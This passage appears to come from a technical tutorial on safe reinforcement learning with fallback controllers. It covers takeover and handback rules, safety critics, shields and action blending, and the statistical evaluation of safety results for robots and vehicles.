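For the penalty weight to grow R-fold over N training steps, its growth factor per step must be $R^{1/N}$. A hundredfold increase over 200,000 steps requires a factor of 1.000023. If the fallback is updated every 5 steps, its factor is the fifth power of this, or 1.000115. Both weights still need a cap in case training runs longer than planned.

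The engineer chooses the fallback's update interval last. To check whether the fallback is out of date, the engineer can save states in which it took over, then train a copy of it for several hundred extra updates while keeping the critic and the model fixed. If the copy's actions have much higher estimated returns or smaller predicted violations in those states, the original is out of date. In the unicycle task, where a metre of progress earns 30 points, a difference of 3 points amounts to only 10 cm, but a difference of 150 points would be a clear reason to shorten the interval. This test assumes that the critic and the model are accurate, so the engineer should also try both versions in the simulator.

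Changing the fallback's interval also changes how often the multiplier updates and how fast the penalty weight grows. In the earlier example, raising the interval from 5 to 10 steps leaves 100 fallback updates and 25 multiplier updates per 1,000 steps, and the penalty weight grows by only about 10% over that period. The engineer should adjust the growth factor at the same time. Otherwise, the effects of a weaker safety penalty could be mistaken for those of an outdated critic.

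For each policy, the log should include the number of updates, the violations, the multipliers and the penalty weight. It should also record the critic's and model's errors on new data, how many steps before each takeover the fallback was last updated, and the result of the catch-up test. Differences between random seeds can be larger than the effect of changing an update interval, so each comparison needs several training runs.

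| Interval | Signs that it is too short | Signs that it is too long |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics model | Training takes longer but the error on new transitions does not fall | The model predicts that actions are safe, but they cause violations in areas the vehicle has recently entered |
| Primary policy's multipliers | The multipliers keep rising after violations have begun to fall, and the policy becomes overcautious | Violations stay level between multiplier updates and drop briefly after each one |
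| Fallback | Its actions in the saved states keep changing, although the critic's average estimate there is steady | The copy in the catch-up test does much better; the vehicle returns to the same trap after the fallback hands back control |
| Fallback's multipliers | The fallback becomes so cautious that it stays at the trap | The fallback violates barrier conditions in states where the primary policy meets them |

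## Deciding when the fallback takes over and when it hands back control

A well-trained fallback protects the system only if it gets control in time. The takeover rule is checked at every step to determine whether the fallback should take over and when the primary policy may resume. Engineers can write the conditions by hand, train a critic to estimate the risk, or simulate what would happen next. They can also mix the two controllers' actions instead of switching between them.

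### Conditions written for each task

Zhao and colleagues' NLBAC uses task-specific tests to detect infeasible states and switch to a fallback. The fallback takes over in the unicycle task when the vehicle has been trapped for some time, and in the car task when the car gets too close to another car. The primary policy resumes control after the vehicle has moved a set distance or a set time has passed.

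Such conditions are easy to inspect and need no training data, but a fixed gap ignores speed, as does a barrier function based only on distance. Suppose the fallback takes over at a gap of 5 m and brakes at 5 m/s² while the car ahead keeps a steady speed. To match that car's speed, it needs 0.4 m at a closing speed of 2 m/s but 10 m at 10 m/s, which is more than the gap allows. The rule should therefore use the spare distance, which is the gap minus the distance needed to brake.

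A timer can also return control while the gap is still too small. Checking the takeover condition again before the handover would prevent this.

### Switching on a learned estimate of risk

*Recovery RL* uses a safety critic instead of hand-written conditions. Let $c_t$ be 1 if the state at step t violates a constraint and 0 otherwise. The critic learns

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t)=c_t+(1-c_t)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big].$$

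The factor $1-c_t$ ends the sum at the first violation, which also ends the episode. The later actions come from whichever controller the rule selects, so the estimate applies to the two controllers working together. If the risk of the primary policy's proposed action exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon_{\text{risk}}$, the recovery policy acts instead. The primary policy resumes at the next step if its new proposed action passes the same test.

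With $\gamma_{\text{risk}}=1$, the critic would estimate the probability of ever violating a constraint. With a smaller value, a violation that is certain to happen in $n$ steps counts as $\gamma_{\text{risk}}^{\,n}$. The published settings for a simple navigation task are $\gamma_{\text{risk}}=0.8$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{risk}}=0.3$, so an accurate critic flags a certain collision at most five steps ahead. Across all seven tasks in the main experiments, this limit ranges from two to eight steps.

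An untrained critic gives no useful warnings, so the method first trains it on recorded violations. For the navigation tasks, the researchers steered a simulated robot from various starting points into the nearest obstacle. For a task in which a gripper must pull out one block without toppling others, they guided the gripper towards the block and added random noise to its movements. On a real surgical robot, they used 6,000 transitions, 649 of which contained violations. The recordings don't have to show the task being completed. Performance was much worse without this pretraining, but freezing the critic and recovery policy afterwards did far less harm.

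The recovery policy's only objective is to minimise $Q_{\text{risk}}(s,\pi_{\text{rec}}(s))$. One version trains a network to do this directly. Another uses a learned model to plan several steps ahead and picks the action sequence with the lowest total risk. The planning version worked better for the block tasks, possibly because it compensates for errors in the critic. Unlike NLBAC's fallback, neither version uses the task reward, so the recovery policy may retreat further than necessary.

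After a takeover, the algorithm stores the step in two buffers. The primary policy's buffer receives the action it proposed, with the reward and next state that the recovery action produced. The buffer for the critic and recovery policy receives the action the robot executed, along with the cost. The recovery policy therefore learns from the results of its own actions, and NLBAC's pseudocode leaves this learning out. In tests where both buffers stored the executed action, the primary policy rarely completed the task.

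A risk threshold, like NLBAC's learned certificate, cannot free a vehicle that is stuck behind an obstacle. A system that must avoid both collisions and getting stuck should combine the critic with a test for lack of progress.

### How often a good critic is wrong

Dangerous steps are usually rare, so even a fairly accurate critic can produce mostly false alarms. If 50 of 10,000 steps are dangerous, a critic that detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless steps raises 45 correct alarms and 199 false ones.

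| | Fallback takes over | Primary policy keeps control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous steps | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Harmless steps | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
| Total | 244 | 9,756 | 10,000 |

Only 45 of the 244 takeovers, or 18%, are justified, and the critic still misses five dangerous steps. *Recovery RL* suggests that the critic could call a human supervisor when a recovery policy is hard to learn. At ten steps per second, this critic would call the supervisor needlessly about every five seconds.

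If an untrained primary policy makes 1,000 of the 10,000 steps dangerous, the same critic triggers 1,080 takeovers, of which 900 are justified. As the policy improves during training, the fallback takes over less often, but a growing share of its takeovers are unnecessary.

With a lower threshold, the critic detects more dangerous steps but raises more false alarms. Suppose lowering it raises the detection rate to 98% and the false-alarm rate to 5%. The critic then misses one dangerous step instead of five, but causes about 300 more unnecessary takeovers. The lower threshold is worthwhile if a missed danger is more than about 75 times as harmful as a false alarm. That is probably true when a miss breaks the robot and a false alarm delays it by a tenth of a second.

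Counting missed steps can obscure how the misses are distributed. The 50 dangerous steps might come from five ten-step approaches to an obstacle. If the critic misses the first step of each approach, the fallback always starts one step late, but if it misses the first five steps of a single approach, the fallback loses half its recovery time in that approach. Engineers should therefore also record the step at which the fallback takes over in each approach.

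### Adding a test for uncertainty

A critic's risk estimate can be low because an action is safe or because the critic has seen too little data to recognise the danger. *SEVI* therefore lets the recovery policy take over if either of two estimates reaches its threshold:

$$\hat Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)\ge\tau_{\text{risk}}\qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}\ge\tau_{\text{epi}} .$$

The second expression measures the critic's uncertainty due to lack of data. For each state and action, the network outputs ν, α and β along with its risk estimate. A higher ν means more evidence supports the estimate. With α = 3 and β = 1, the uncertainty is 0.5 at ν = 1 and 0.05 at ν = 10. The threshold was 0.45 for a real robot inserting a USB connector, so only the first case would cause a takeover. The critic's training loss penalizes high values of ν and α when the prediction is far from its target.

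A common alternative is to train several critics and measure how much they disagree. On the real robot, this took 8.2 milliseconds per decision, compared with 2.6 for *SEVI*. Both fit easily into the robot's 100-millisecond control step, so the difference matters mainly for machines with shorter control steps.

The group set both thresholds using 50 successful and 50 failed runs, then kept them fixed throughout training. Changing both by 20% altered the success rate by less than 9% in every task.

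*SEVI* trains its recovery policy entirely offline because trying out actions near failure could damage the robot or require a person to step in. A human operator demonstrated how to return from near-failure states to safer ones, 150 times for each simulated task and 200 times for the real one. Training uses $-\hat Q_{\text{risk}}$ as the reward and keeps the policy close to the demonstrated actions. *Recovery RL* continues to train its recovery policy during operation, although its network version adds no random exploration.

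Because the recovery policy is trained offline, it cannot learn from its own failures. It may also be poorly prepared for takeovers caused by uncertainty, because its reward depends only on the estimated risk. If the critic underestimates the risk in an unfamiliar area, this reward will not train the recovery policy to leave. Demonstrations that start in unfamiliar areas would help.

The primary policy resumes when its proposed action passes both tests. Its buffer stores the action the robot carried out, so it has no record of what followed a blocked action. The policy may therefore continue to overrate that action. *Recovery RL* avoids this problem by storing the proposed action instead. In the USB task, interventions still became less frequent as the policy improved. Each policy also learned from 50 successful demonstrations of its task, which may have helped.

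### Simulating ahead before accepting an action

A *shield* checks each proposed action before the system carries it out and replaces any that fail. RLBUS and PS2-RL check actions by predicting the backup policy's trajectory with an exact model. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) learn the model during training in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*. They start with a simple backup controller and a certified region that it never leaves.

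At each step, the shield predicts what would happen if the system took the primary policy's proposed action and then followed the backup for N steps. Each prediction is a region that should contain the true state with high probability. The shield accepts the action if every region satisfies the constraints and the last one lies inside the certified region. Otherwise the backup acts. Because the predictions use only one action from the primary policy, the safety proof does not depend on how that policy works.

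The allowed risk per step determines the guarantee for a whole episode. If the risk is at most 0.0001 per step, a 1,000-step episode is safe with a probability of at least 90%. Testing such small risks with random simulations would be slow. According to a formula that Goodall and Belardinelli cite, a per-step risk of 0.00001 and 99% confidence would require about 460,000 simulations per decision. Their paper gives 46,000, which matches a risk of 0.0001. Goodall and Belardinelli's method instead calculates the regions directly.

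The guarantee requires a model that estimates its own errors correctly. Early in training, the model's error estimates were wrong and some violations occurred. At the end of training, no violations occurred in any of the reported tasks, but on a simulated hopping robot the shield intervened at every step, so the primary policy never controlled the robot. The robot still stayed upright and earned the full reward for surviving. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest that complex robots may need better backup controllers that can stabilise them from a wider range of states.

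### Rapid switching

If the same threshold determines when the fallback takes over and when it hands back control, the two controllers can keep reversing each other's moves. Suppose a fallback takes over whenever a robot is less than 1 m from a wall and moves it 5 cm farther away per step, while the primary policy moves it 5 cm closer. At the threshold, control switches at every step. If the primary policy resumes only at 1.5 m, each controller acts for 11 steps at a time. Separate thresholds make switching less frequent, but the robot still makes no progress.

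*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses a different test for handing back control. The fallback takes over when a four-legged robot exceeds limits on height, tilt, sideways speed or roll rate. Before returning control, the algorithm uses an approximate model to simulate the primary policy for w steps. The policy resumes only if the robot stays within the limits throughout the simulation.

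In the wall example, a look-ahead of 20 steps keeps the fallback in control until the robot is 2 m from the wall. The primary policy then gets more uninterrupted experience, at least 20 steps before the next takeover, but the cycle repeats for as long as the policy keeps driving towards the wall.

Yang and colleagues varied both the look-ahead and the limits while a simulated robot learned to walk with its feet close together. Each time step lasts 0.016 s, and the results are averages over five runs.

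| Setting | Falls in training | Uses of the fallback | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No look-ahead | 551 | 106,280 | 1,517 |
| Look-ahead of 10 steps | 335 | 116,155 | 1,575 |
| Look-ahead of 20 steps | 204 | 194,198 | 1,433 |
| Look-ahead of 10 steps, sideways-speed and roll-rate limits halved | 275 | 246,651 | 677 |

The 20-step look-ahead prevented more falls than the stricter limits and reduced reward much less, but it used the fallback more than the shorter look-ahead did. The look-ahead simulation took too much computing time on the real robot, so the robot instead ran the fallback for one second after each takeover. Engineers can use this simple remedy without a model.

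*SEVI* has no separate return test, and its paper acknowledges that repeated switching can occur near failure boundaries early in training.

### Blending the two controllers' actions

Even a well-timed switch can disturb the system. Yang and colleagues found that falls were more common when a robot learned to pace, moving both legs on one side together. They attribute this partly to the sudden change between the pacing gait and the fallback's gait.

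Blending avoids an abrupt change. Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems*, combine a safe controller's action with a learned one in their method, RL-AR:

$$a=\beta(s)\,a_{\text{safe}}+\big(1-\beta(s)\big)\,a_{\text{learned}} .$$

The safe controller plans ahead using an estimated model with built-in safety constraints. A network chooses the safe controller's weight, β(s), for each state. β starts close to 1, so the safe controller dominates. For example, if the safe controller would brake at 4 m/s², the learned policy would accelerate at 1 m/s² and β = 0.9, the car brakes at 3.5 m/s². Training then adjusts β to maximise the estimated return of the combined action.

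Tian and colleagues prove that if the learned policy converges to a unique optimum, the best value of the weight β is zero in every state, which leaves the safe controller with no influence. In rarely visited states, β should stay near 1 because few updates have changed it. But a neural network shares its parameters between states, so training in familiar states may also lower β in unfamiliar ones. Safety affects the training of β only through the reward, so a reward that penalizes a failure too lightly could shift control to the learned policy too early.

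In four simulated tasks, including blood-glucose control, RL-AR had no failures in the first 100 training episodes. The safe controller alone had none either, so blending preserved existing safety while the learned policy improved. RL-AR failed in the glucose task when two parameters of the simulated patient were three eighths or less of their estimated values. The safe controller's inaccurate model caused all these failures.

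Blending can also produce an unsafe action from two safe ones. If one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, their average may lead straight into it. Blending two safe actions is reliable only when every action between them is also safe. Insulin dosing may meet this condition, since a dose between two safe doses is normally safe, but steering around obstacles often does not.

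The methods also differ in what the primary policy learns from a step on which the fallback acts or contributes.

| Method | When the fallback acts | When the primary policy resumes | What the primary policy learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLBAC | Vehicle trapped or too close to another | After a set distance or time | Nothing, according to the pseudocode |
| *Recovery RL* | Estimated risk above a threshold | Proposed action passes the same test | Proposed action with the actual outcome |
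| *SEVI* | Risk or uncertainty reaches a threshold | Proposed action passes both tests | Executed action with its outcome |
| Goodall and Belardinelli | Simulated recovery fails | Simulated recovery succeeds | Simulated runs without the shield |
| Yang and colleagues | Robot exceeds limits | Simulated primary policy stays within limits | Proposed action with the actual outcome and a penalty |
| Tian and colleagues | Always, with a variable weight | No switch | Combined action with its outcome |

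### Takeovers that come too late

With the *Recovery RL* settings for simple navigation, the critic flags a certain collision five steps before it happens, when the state may already be irrecoverable. At 20 m/s with 0.1 s steps, the car would then be 10 m from the obstacle and would still hit it at about 17 m/s under full braking.

The car takes 40 steps to stop, so $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ must be at least 0.971 to flag an inevitable collision that far ahead with the same threshold. *Recovery RL* warns that a value too close to 1 spreads the estimated risk so widely that safe and unsafe states become hard to tell apart. If a good enough model is available, a shield avoids this compromise by simulating whether the fallback still has time.

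Engineers can also check which controller was active when each violation occurred. In the gripper task without a moving obstacle, the recovery policy was already acting in more than 95% of violations, so the critic had detected the danger, but either the takeover came too late or the recovery policy chose poor actions. To separate these causes, an engineer can restart the simulation 10 or 20 steps before each takeover with the fallback in control. If the fallback now avoids the violation, the rule should trigger earlier. Otherwise, the fallback probably needs more training, although some of those earlier states may also be irrecoverable.

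### A primary policy that leans on the fallback

Mao and colleagues penalize their load balancer for time under the fallback so that it does not trigger the fallback on purpose. Yang and colleagues similarly subtract 1 from the reward at each step when the fallback acts. They store the policy's proposed action with the reduced reward, so the policy learns which proposals lead to a takeover.

The right charge depends on the reward scale. If the fallback earns 3 per step and an untrained policy earns 1, the charge must exceed 2 to make the fallback less attractive. False alarms limit how high the charge can usefully go. In the earlier example, 199 of 244 charges would punish harmless actions, and the policy might learn to avoid good routes. Reducing false alarms should therefore come before raising the charge.

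A policy can also come to depend on the fallback without seeking it out, as PS2-RL's primary policy came to depend on its projection layer. Goodall and Belardinelli train their primary policy on unshielded simulated runs that end at the first unsafe state, so the policy loses all later reward. The trained policy was still unsafe without the shield.

Takeovers may become less frequent because the critic has become less sensitive, not because the primary policy has become safe, so engineers should test the policy in a simulator with the fallback switched off. If it fails there, they should keep the same fallback and takeover rule at deployment.

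### A critic without the right data

Every violation that *Recovery RL* recorded in the surgical robot's obstacle-avoidance task happened while the primary policy was in control. The critic had not detected the danger, so a better recovery policy would not have helped.

Data that exaggerate the danger cause the opposite error. Yang and colleagues argue that a critic trained on data from a policy that deliberately violates constraints can be too cautious about an ordinary policy. In their walking task, *Recovery RL* used the fallback about four times as often as their own method with a 10-step look-ahead, yet the robot fell more often. Their version of *Recovery RL* stopped training the recovery policy before the primary policy started learning, so the comparison did not fully test the original method.

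*SEVI*'s uncertainty test helps when the critic reports high uncertainty in situations where it lacks data, but these uncertainty estimates are themselves learned. Adding distracting objects and changing the cable layout in the USB task cut the share of unsafe runs that the critic detected from 82% to 57%. Engineers should therefore add the dangers it missed to the training data and retest it under new conditions.

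If the robot changes, for example because a joint wears out, collecting enough new violations can be impractical. *MESA* (Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) trains the safety critic on recordings from many versions of a system with different dynamics, to find initial weights that can be adapted to a new version in a few gradient steps. Adaptation uses a dataset 10 to 100 times smaller than those used in training.

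These recordings are mostly of violations, so the adapted critic starts overcautious. Luo and colleagues consider this useful because the critic prevents violations at first and becomes less pessimistic as it learns from the new primary policy. In simulations, the method reduced violations by up to half compared with earlier approaches. It still needs some recorded data from the changed system, including examples of danger, before the primary policy starts learning on that system.

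## Judging safety in training, in simulation and on real robots

A fallback controller can reduce violations while the primary policy is learning, in simulated tests of the finished system, or on a physical machine. Success in one setting doesn't guarantee success in the others. Suppose method A violates a constraint in 200 of its first 300 training episodes and never again, while method B violates it in every tenth episode. After 2,000 episodes, both have violated it in 200 episodes. Method A is the better choice for an engineer who trains in a simulator and deploys only the final policy, but neither method is fit for training on an expensive robot.

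The main experiments on two-controller systems counted different things.

| Experiment | While learning, in simulation | Finished system, in simulation | On hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford actor-critic, 2023 | Two tasks, ten runs each | – | – |
| NLBAC, 2024 | One task, ten runs | – | – |
| NLBAC, 2025 | Four tasks, ten runs each (five for one task) | Two tasks under changed conditions | – |
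| *Recovery RL*, 2020 | Six tasks, ten runs per method | – | One task, three runs per method |
| Legged locomotion, 2022 | Four tasks, five runs each | – | Three tasks, 115 minutes |

Both hardware experiments counted violations during training, so neither gives a failure rate for a finished controller.

### What the Oxford simulations compare

In 2023, Zhao and colleagues tested their actor-critic method, with its quadratic-program fallback, on the unicycle and car-following tasks. They compared it with LAC, which learns a Lyapunov function, and with three algorithms that limit cumulative cost: CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian. Their method earned more reward in fewer episodes than all four, with far fewer safety violations. In car following, violations quickly fell to zero and then stayed close to it.

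None of the four competing methods used barrier functions, so the barriers alone may explain most of the difference. The group also tested its own method without the Lyapunov condition. In car following, violations fell to zero just as quickly, which suggests that the condition contributed little to safety there. This test does not isolate the fallback's effect either, because without the Lyapunov condition there is no conflict for the fallback to resolve.

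The NLBAC experiments added a stronger competitor, SAC-RCBF, which combines soft actor-critic with barrier functions and uses a quadratic program to correct actions before the system carries them out. It needs an engineer's model of the system, and a Gaussian process estimates that model's errors. In the 2024 car-following experiment by Zhao and colleagues, SAC-RCBF had a good model and caused no violations during training. NLBAC started without a model and came close to zero violations only late in training, but it earned more reward throughout. An engineer who has a good model and must train on the real machine would have reason to prefer SAC-RCBF.

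In 2025, Zhao and colleagues averaged reward and safety cost over the last 50 training episodes. Each cell below lists the reward, then the safety cost.

| Method | Unicycle | Car following | Quadcopter | Second aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLBAC, barrier written in advance, with fallback | 692.6 / 0.00 | 185.3 / 0.00 | 1,498.5 / 0.66 | – |
| NLBAC, learned certificate, no fallback | 663.7 / 0.51 | – | 1,498.6 / 0.28 | 259.3 / 0.09 |
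| SAC-RCBF | 489.8 / 0.00 | 155.3 / 0.00 | 82.3 / 4.54 | – |
| CPO | 221.1 / 4.99 | 1.8 / 63.21 | −1,286.9 / 921,073 | 239.3 / 207.69 |
| LAC | −261.1 / 53.99 | 38.2 / 137.52 | −403.5 / 259,311 | 109.3 / 1,624.35 |

The safety cost depends on how severe violations are as well as how many occur. On the quadcopter, it grows as the aircraft flies further beyond its permitted range, which is why CPO's cost is 921,073. A few disastrous episodes can therefore dominate an average, and NLBAC's 0.66 could reflect many slight violations or a few serious ones. The share of episodes with at least one violation would have been easier to interpret.

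The rewards also need to be converted into task outcomes. In car following, each time step in the desired range earns 2 points, so NLBAC's lead of 30 points over SAC-RCBF equals 15 more steps in that range, or 0.3 seconds, if both methods used the same control effort. In the unicycle task, NLBAC leads by 203 points, and each missed arrival accounts for a difference of 500. If missed arrivals explained the whole lead, SAC-RCBF would have missed the destination in about four more episodes out of every ten than NLBAC. The lead could have other causes, because the reward also depends on speed and progress.

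None of these comparisons isolates the fallback. NLBAC and SAC-RCBF differ in their models, their use of a Lyapunov condition, how they enforce the barriers, and whether they have a separate fallback. The two NLBAC variants differ in both the fallback and the barrier function. The variant with a fallback had the lower safety cost on the unicycle but the higher one on the quadcopter. The only ablation in the 2025 experiments compares ways of updating the multipliers. A simple experiment could isolate the fallback by switching it off while keeping the written barrier, the Lyapunov condition and the learned model. If the unicycle then got stuck more often but did not collide more often, that would show that the fallback helps with progress and not with safety.

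The shaded bands mean different things in different published graphs. In the 2023 and 2024 graphs, they show one standard deviation, which measures how much individual runs differ. In the 2025 graphs, they show the standard error, which measures the uncertainty in the average. With ten runs, the standard error is less than a third of the standard deviation, so the 2025 curves look steadier even if the runs vary just as much.

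### One number for progress and safety

A policy that never moves may never violate a constraint, so a violation count means little without a measure of progress. *Recovery RL* combines the two in a ratio,

$$\frac{1+\text{successes so far}}{1+\text{violations so far}},$$

which it tracks throughout training. The added ones prevent division by zero. By this measure, the method did between 2 and 20 times as well as the next best method across the six simulated tasks, which comprised four navigation tasks and two in which a gripper extracts a block.

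The ratio doesn't show how many violations occurred. Nine successes without a violation give a ratio of 10, but so do 99 successes with nine violations and 999 with 99. If each violation breaks a robot arm, these results are very different. The ratio is also very sensitive when violations are rare. After 99 successes, the first violation cuts it from 100 to 50. The paper's supplement also reports successes and violations separately, which is more useful to an engineer who can estimate what a violation would cost. By those counts, *Recovery RL* was generally among the safest methods, but not always the safest. In tasks where a competitor had fewer violations, *Recovery RL* succeeded more often.

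The experiment is better designed than the Oxford ones to test the value of a separate fallback. Four of the six competitors used the same safety critic as *Recovery RL*, pretrained on the same recorded violations, which rules out better information about danger as the explanation for its advantage over those four. One of them, SQRL, also rejects risky actions at run time, but it draws new actions from the primary policy until one passes the test, whereas *Recovery RL* switches to a second policy. The comparison with SQRL is imperfect because SQRL also penalises risk in the primary policy's objective.

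The researchers supplied 20,000 recorded transitions for the simulated block task, but the method still performed well with 1,000. Below that number, performance dropped sharply.

In the physical task, a surgical research robot used only a camera image to move the tip of its instrument to within 2 mm of a target without touching any obstacles. The researchers ran each method three times and report a ratio three times as good as the next best method's. The other methods were an unconstrained policy and a single policy with a Lagrange multiplier. Three runs per method can show a large effect, but chance can still strongly influence the result. If two methods were equally good, all three runs of the first would beat all three runs of the second one time in twenty.

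The count also starts after pretraining, so it leaves out the violations the researchers caused deliberately to train the safety critic. These violations may do less harm than accidental ones, but they still belong in the total if the aim is to protect the robot from damage.

### Falls by a simulated robot and a real one

A walking robot is a harder test because it can fall even if it does nothing. Yang and colleagues report 48.6% fewer falls on average in simulation than with four other methods. One optimised reward alone, one subtracted a penalty for falling from the reward, one corrected its policy after every update to keep it within a cost limit, and the last was *Recovery RL*.

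The percentage doesn't measure how often the robot still fell. It fell in 2.46% of training trajectories, or 335 times, while learning to walk with its feet close together. The rate was 7.19% for balancing on two legs and 9.50% for pacing. A method that halves the number of falls can still leave hundreds, which are harmless in a simulator but would probably wreck a real robot.

This later study also tested *Recovery RL*, which led to 603 falls and a final reward of 894 in the narrow-footed walking task. The new method did much better with its usual ten-step look-ahead. Without the look-ahead, it led to 551 falls, which is too close to the *Recovery RL* result to show a difference in safety, given spreads of 84 for the new method and 50 for *Recovery RL*. The look-ahead therefore seems to account for most of the reduction in falls, although the higher reward appeared without it too. The paper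 gives the spread in falls for the ten-step setting as 34 in one place and 234 in another. At least one must be an error, and the larger value would make even the result with the look-ahead uncertain.

The real robot fell fewer than five times in 115 minutes. The primary policy still learned to improve energy efficiency by 34%, place the feet 40.9% closer together, and double how long the robot could keep jumping on two legs. This is good evidence that a fallback need not prevent learning on hardware.

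It is weaker evidence that results from simulation carry over, because the two systems differed in almost every part.

| | Simulation | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | Laikago, 24 kg | A1, 12.7 kg |
| Fallback | Network trained in simulation | Predictive controller tuned in simulation |
| Return to the primary policy | After a look-ahead of ten steps | After one second |
| Tasks | Efficient gait, narrow-footed walking, two-leg balance, pacing | The first three |
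| Starting policy | Untrained | Untrained, except for two-leg balance |

Yang and colleagues also tried a trained network as the fallback on the real robot, but the tuned predictive controller worked better. They suggest that a controller with fewer adjustable parameters is less affected by differences between simulation and reality. The low number of falls on hardware therefore came from pairing a conventional fallback with a learning primary policy, and it does not support training both. They also adjusted the takeover limits on the real robot while a random policy controlled it. A replication should count falls from that stage in its total.

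The 2026 study *SEVI* supports the basic design of *Recovery RL* with USB-connector trials on a real robot. However, *SEVI*'s critic missed more unsafe runs after the scene was changed, so a good safety record in one setting may not carry over to another. Another 2026 study, by Yun and colleagues, tested finished policies separately from training. Its results show how safe the policies are once trained, which the older learning curves do not, but only in simulation.

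### How far a clean record reaches

A test without failures does not prove that the failure rate is zero. Suppose the system fails in each trial with probability p, independently of the other trials. The chance of n clean trials in a row is $(1-p)^n$. At p = 1% and n = 300, it is $0.99^{300}$, or about 4.9%. Three hundred clean trials are therefore unlikely unless the failure rate is below about 1%. In general, the highest rate consistent with a clean record at 95% confidence is

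$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

| Clean trials | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

If one failure occurs, the engineer needs 473 trials to support the same 1% limit, and if two occur, the engineer needs 628. Whether 1% is good enough depends on how often the machine runs. A delivery robot that makes 100 trips a day and fails on 1% of them has an accident about once a day.

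The same reasoning applies to the time on hardware, where "fewer than five" falls could mean four. If falls happen independently and at a constant rate, four falls in 115 minutes are consistent with a true rate of up to 4.8 per hour. Even no falls in that time would be consistent with a rate of up to 1.6 per hour. But the rate changes as the policy learns, so the figure for the whole session doesn't describe the rate at the start or the end.

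The formula requires independent trials. Three hundred drives towards the same wall from nearly the same starting point are closer to one trial repeated 300 times than to 300 independent trials. The starting states, obstacles, loads and surfaces should vary as they will in use.

Engineers also have to decide what counts as a trial. The 2025 car-following result covers ten training runs, with 50 late episodes in each. If all 500 episodes were clean and independent, they would support a failure rate below about 0.6% for episodes of that kind. But an engineer who reruns the published code gets a new policy, and wants to know how often training produces an unsafe one. For that question, each run is one trial, and even ten clean runs cannot rule out a 26% chance that the next one will be unsafe. The 10,000 clean episodes per task in Yun and colleagues' tests also came from only ten policies. Their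 case is stronger because a proof covers every policy the method can produce, provided that the model is exact.

Choosing a policy because it had no failures in testing can also make it look safer than it is. Suppose a team trains five policies, each with a true failure rate of 2%, and tests each one for 100 episodes. Each policy has a 13% chance of finishing without a failure, but the chance that at least one of the five does so is 51%. If the team deploys whichever policy had no failures, that result is very weak evidence of its safety. The team should choose a policy using one set of trials and then measure its failure rate on a new set.

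Comparing two rare failure rates takes even more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 1% and 2% at the usual 5% significance level, an engineer needs about 2,300 trials per method. Starting both methods from the same states can reduce that number by removing some of the variation between trials. Running that many trials on hardware is usually impractical, so most small improvements in safety can only be shown in simulation.

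### Changed conditions

A test without safety violations is evidence of safety only under the conditions tested. Zhao and colleagues ran trained NLBAC policies in simulations that differed from training. For the unicycle, they varied the strength of a slope in ten steps and, in a separate test, made the vehicle move at 0.6 to 1.5 times the commanded speed. For the quadcopter, they added a horizontal wind, then changed how strongly the aircraft responds to turning commands, from 0.6 to 1.5 times normal.

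The safety cost stayed at or near zero in all these tests, although the unicycle's reward fell noticeably when its speed changed. Plain soft actor-critic kept a high reward but violated the constraints. SAC-RCBF was similarly safe but earned less reward.

These are useful results for a learned policy with no filter at run time. But the unicycle is an easy test because it has no momentum. With a time step of 0.02 s and a command of 1 m/s, a factor of 1.5 makes it move 3 cm per step instead of 2 cm, and it can stop in the next step. A factor below 1 slows it down, which often makes the task safer. The car in the earlier examples would be a harder test, because weaker brakes can make a collision unavoidable before the controller reacts.

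The group also changed one condition at a time, and all the tests concern motion. None of them gives the controller a false position reading, and a policy that tolerates wind may still fail if its position estimate is half a second old.

### Carrying a safety certificate to the full system

Engineers often prove safety for a reduced model, because a model with four state variables is far easier to analyse than a robot with forty. The proof applies to the robot only if they can bound the difference between the model and the robot.

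Let z be the part of the robot's state that the reduced model describes, and h a barrier function of z. Suppose the model's prediction of the next z is never wrong by more than e, and h changes by at most K for each unit of change in z. If an action satisfies the barrier condition in the model, the real robot satisfies

$$h(z_{t+1})\ \ge\ (1-\eta)\,h(z_t)-Ke .$$

The error can recur at every step, but it doesn't add up without limit, because the barrier condition requires the system to recover part of any deficit. If the robot starts with h ≥ 0 and an action that satisfies the model's condition is always available, h never falls below

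$$-\frac{Ke}{\eta}.$$

If a barrier measures distance in metres, so that K = 1, and the prediction error is up to 2 cm per step, the robot may enter the forbidden region by up to 20 cm with η = 0.1, but only up to 4 cm with η = 0.5. A small η is usually considered cautious because, with an exact model, it makes the robot approach the boundary slowly. With an inexact model, it also lets the robot correct its errors slowly, so the robot may go further into the forbidden region.

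The remedy is for the controller to treat h = Ke/η as the boundary instead of h = 0, so that in the worst case the robot reaches the true boundary but does not cross it. In the example with η = 0.1, the robot has to keep an extra 20 cm from every obstacle. That may be acceptable in a warehouse but could stop the robot from passing through a narrow doorway, in which case the engineer would need a better model or a larger η.

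The reserve works only if the robot can still satisfy the model's condition when it reaches the new boundary. If a car needs full braking to satisfy that condition, it cannot brake harder to compensate for brakes that are weaker than the model assumes. The prediction error must therefore cover the fallback's actions as well as ordinary driving.

Some errors also grow with speed, and one fixed reserve handles them poorly. Suppose the reduced model assumes that the brakes act at once, but on the real car they take effect after 0.3 s. At 20 m/s, the car travels 6 m in that time, while at 5 m/s it travels 1.5 m. A reserve of 6 m at all speeds would be wasteful. The engineer can instead include the delay in the barrier function:

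$$h=d-\frac{v^2}{10}-0.3\,v .$$

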